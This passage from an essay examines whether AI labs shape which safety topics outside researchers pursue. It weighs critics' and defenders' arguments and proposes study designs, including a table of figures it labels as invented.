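Critics also object to what the labs' agenda leaves out. *Brainrot* argues that the industry and technical researchers overlook addiction to AI and the loss of skills from relying on it. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from companies or universities on addiction to AI or on people forming relationships with it. University researchers may lack the data to study these problems, or they may have adopted the companies' priorities.

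Strauss and colleagues also see the labs' influence in how researchers describe bias. It used to be mainly a statistical matter, such as whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. They argue that companies increasingly treat it as a matter of a model's personality, which the developer can correct before release. An outsider who accepts this description will study the model's character instead of the decisions that people make with it. However, the evidence for the change comes from the companies' own research and doesn't show that many outsiders now describe bias this way.

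Defenders of the labs reply that outsiders have good reasons to follow the labs' research. The labs have the most capable models, records of how people use those models, and many of the best researchers, so they often see a new problem first. Anthropic's study of its own production training is an example. On this view, if a lab finds that a method works, other researchers should take it up.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts. One thought it a problem that people assume "the AI labs have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about", because companies have a commercial reason to make their models look robust. Another wanted companies to be more academic in how they do risky research. A third thought there was prejudice on both sides, with some people in AI safety dismissing universities because little of the good research had come from them.

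The defenders' argument is convincing for topics where a lab publishes enough for others to check its results. It is less convincing where outsiders have to trust a lab's claims about which problems are urgent, especially if the lab withholds its less favourable findings.

### A test that could separate influence from evidence

The two case histories can't show how much influence the labs have, because researchers inside and outside the labs saw the same evidence at about the same time. A better test would be to see what outsiders do when a lab drops a topic for reasons unrelated to the topic's promise, such as a budget cut or the departure of a team's leaders. Outsiders who were responding to evidence should carry on, while many of those who were following the lab should leave.

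DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders is a poor case for this test because the lab published scientific reasons for it. OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation is a better one. OpenAI had announced no scientific result against the topic, but it disbanded the team behind the work in May 2024 after both team leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, soon joined Anthropic to continue similar research, so the topic kept some support from the labs. A convincing study would need several such cases.

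For each case, researchers could compare outside groups that have close ties to the lab, such as a grant, a mentor or a former employee, with groups that don't. They should also track similar topics that the lab did not drop, to allow for general changes in the field. Each figure in this example is an invented number of papers per year.

| Outside groups | Dropped topic, before | Dropped topic, after | Similar topics, before | Similar topics, after |
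|---|---|---|---|---|
| With close ties to the lab | 40 | 25 | 40 | 44 |
| Without close ties | 40 | 36 | 40 | 44 |

Without the lab's decision, each kind of group would probably have published about 44 papers on the dropped topic, as it did on the similar ones. The groups with close ties published 19 fewer than that, and the others published 8 fewer. The difference of 11 papers is an estimate of how much the ties mattered.

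This estimate could be too low, because groups without close ties also read the lab's publications and may copy its choices. It could also be too high, because groups with close ties might hear privately that the lab's experiments had failed and so be responding to evidence. Some may also stop because their grant has run out, which is still a form of influence but has little to do with the lab's papers.

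The comparison topics are essential because AI topics rise and fall so abruptly that past trends are a poor guide. Khanbayov and Kurban used patterns in earlier publications to predict which topics were about to surge, and only 27% of their predictions were right. Researchers should also date each paper by its first preprint and measure each topic as a share of all safety papers, since growth in the whole field could hide a topic's decline.

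*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) makes a simpler comparison, looking at how common industry ties are across topics. It found ties in 49% of published research on social media. They were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work, whereas the share should be similar across topics if companies had no effect on what gets studied. The same method would be easy to apply to AI safety, but it can't show whether companies changed what researchers studied or supported people already studying topics the companies liked.

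A separate experiment could test whether outsiders adopt the labs' definition of alignment. Researchers could write short descriptions of safety projects, attribute each one at random to a lab or a university, and ask people in the field whether it counts as alignment research. If the same project counted more often when it was attributed to a lab, the labs would have some power over the definition. Finding no difference would not rule out their influence, because respondents might have learned their definition from the labs years earlier.
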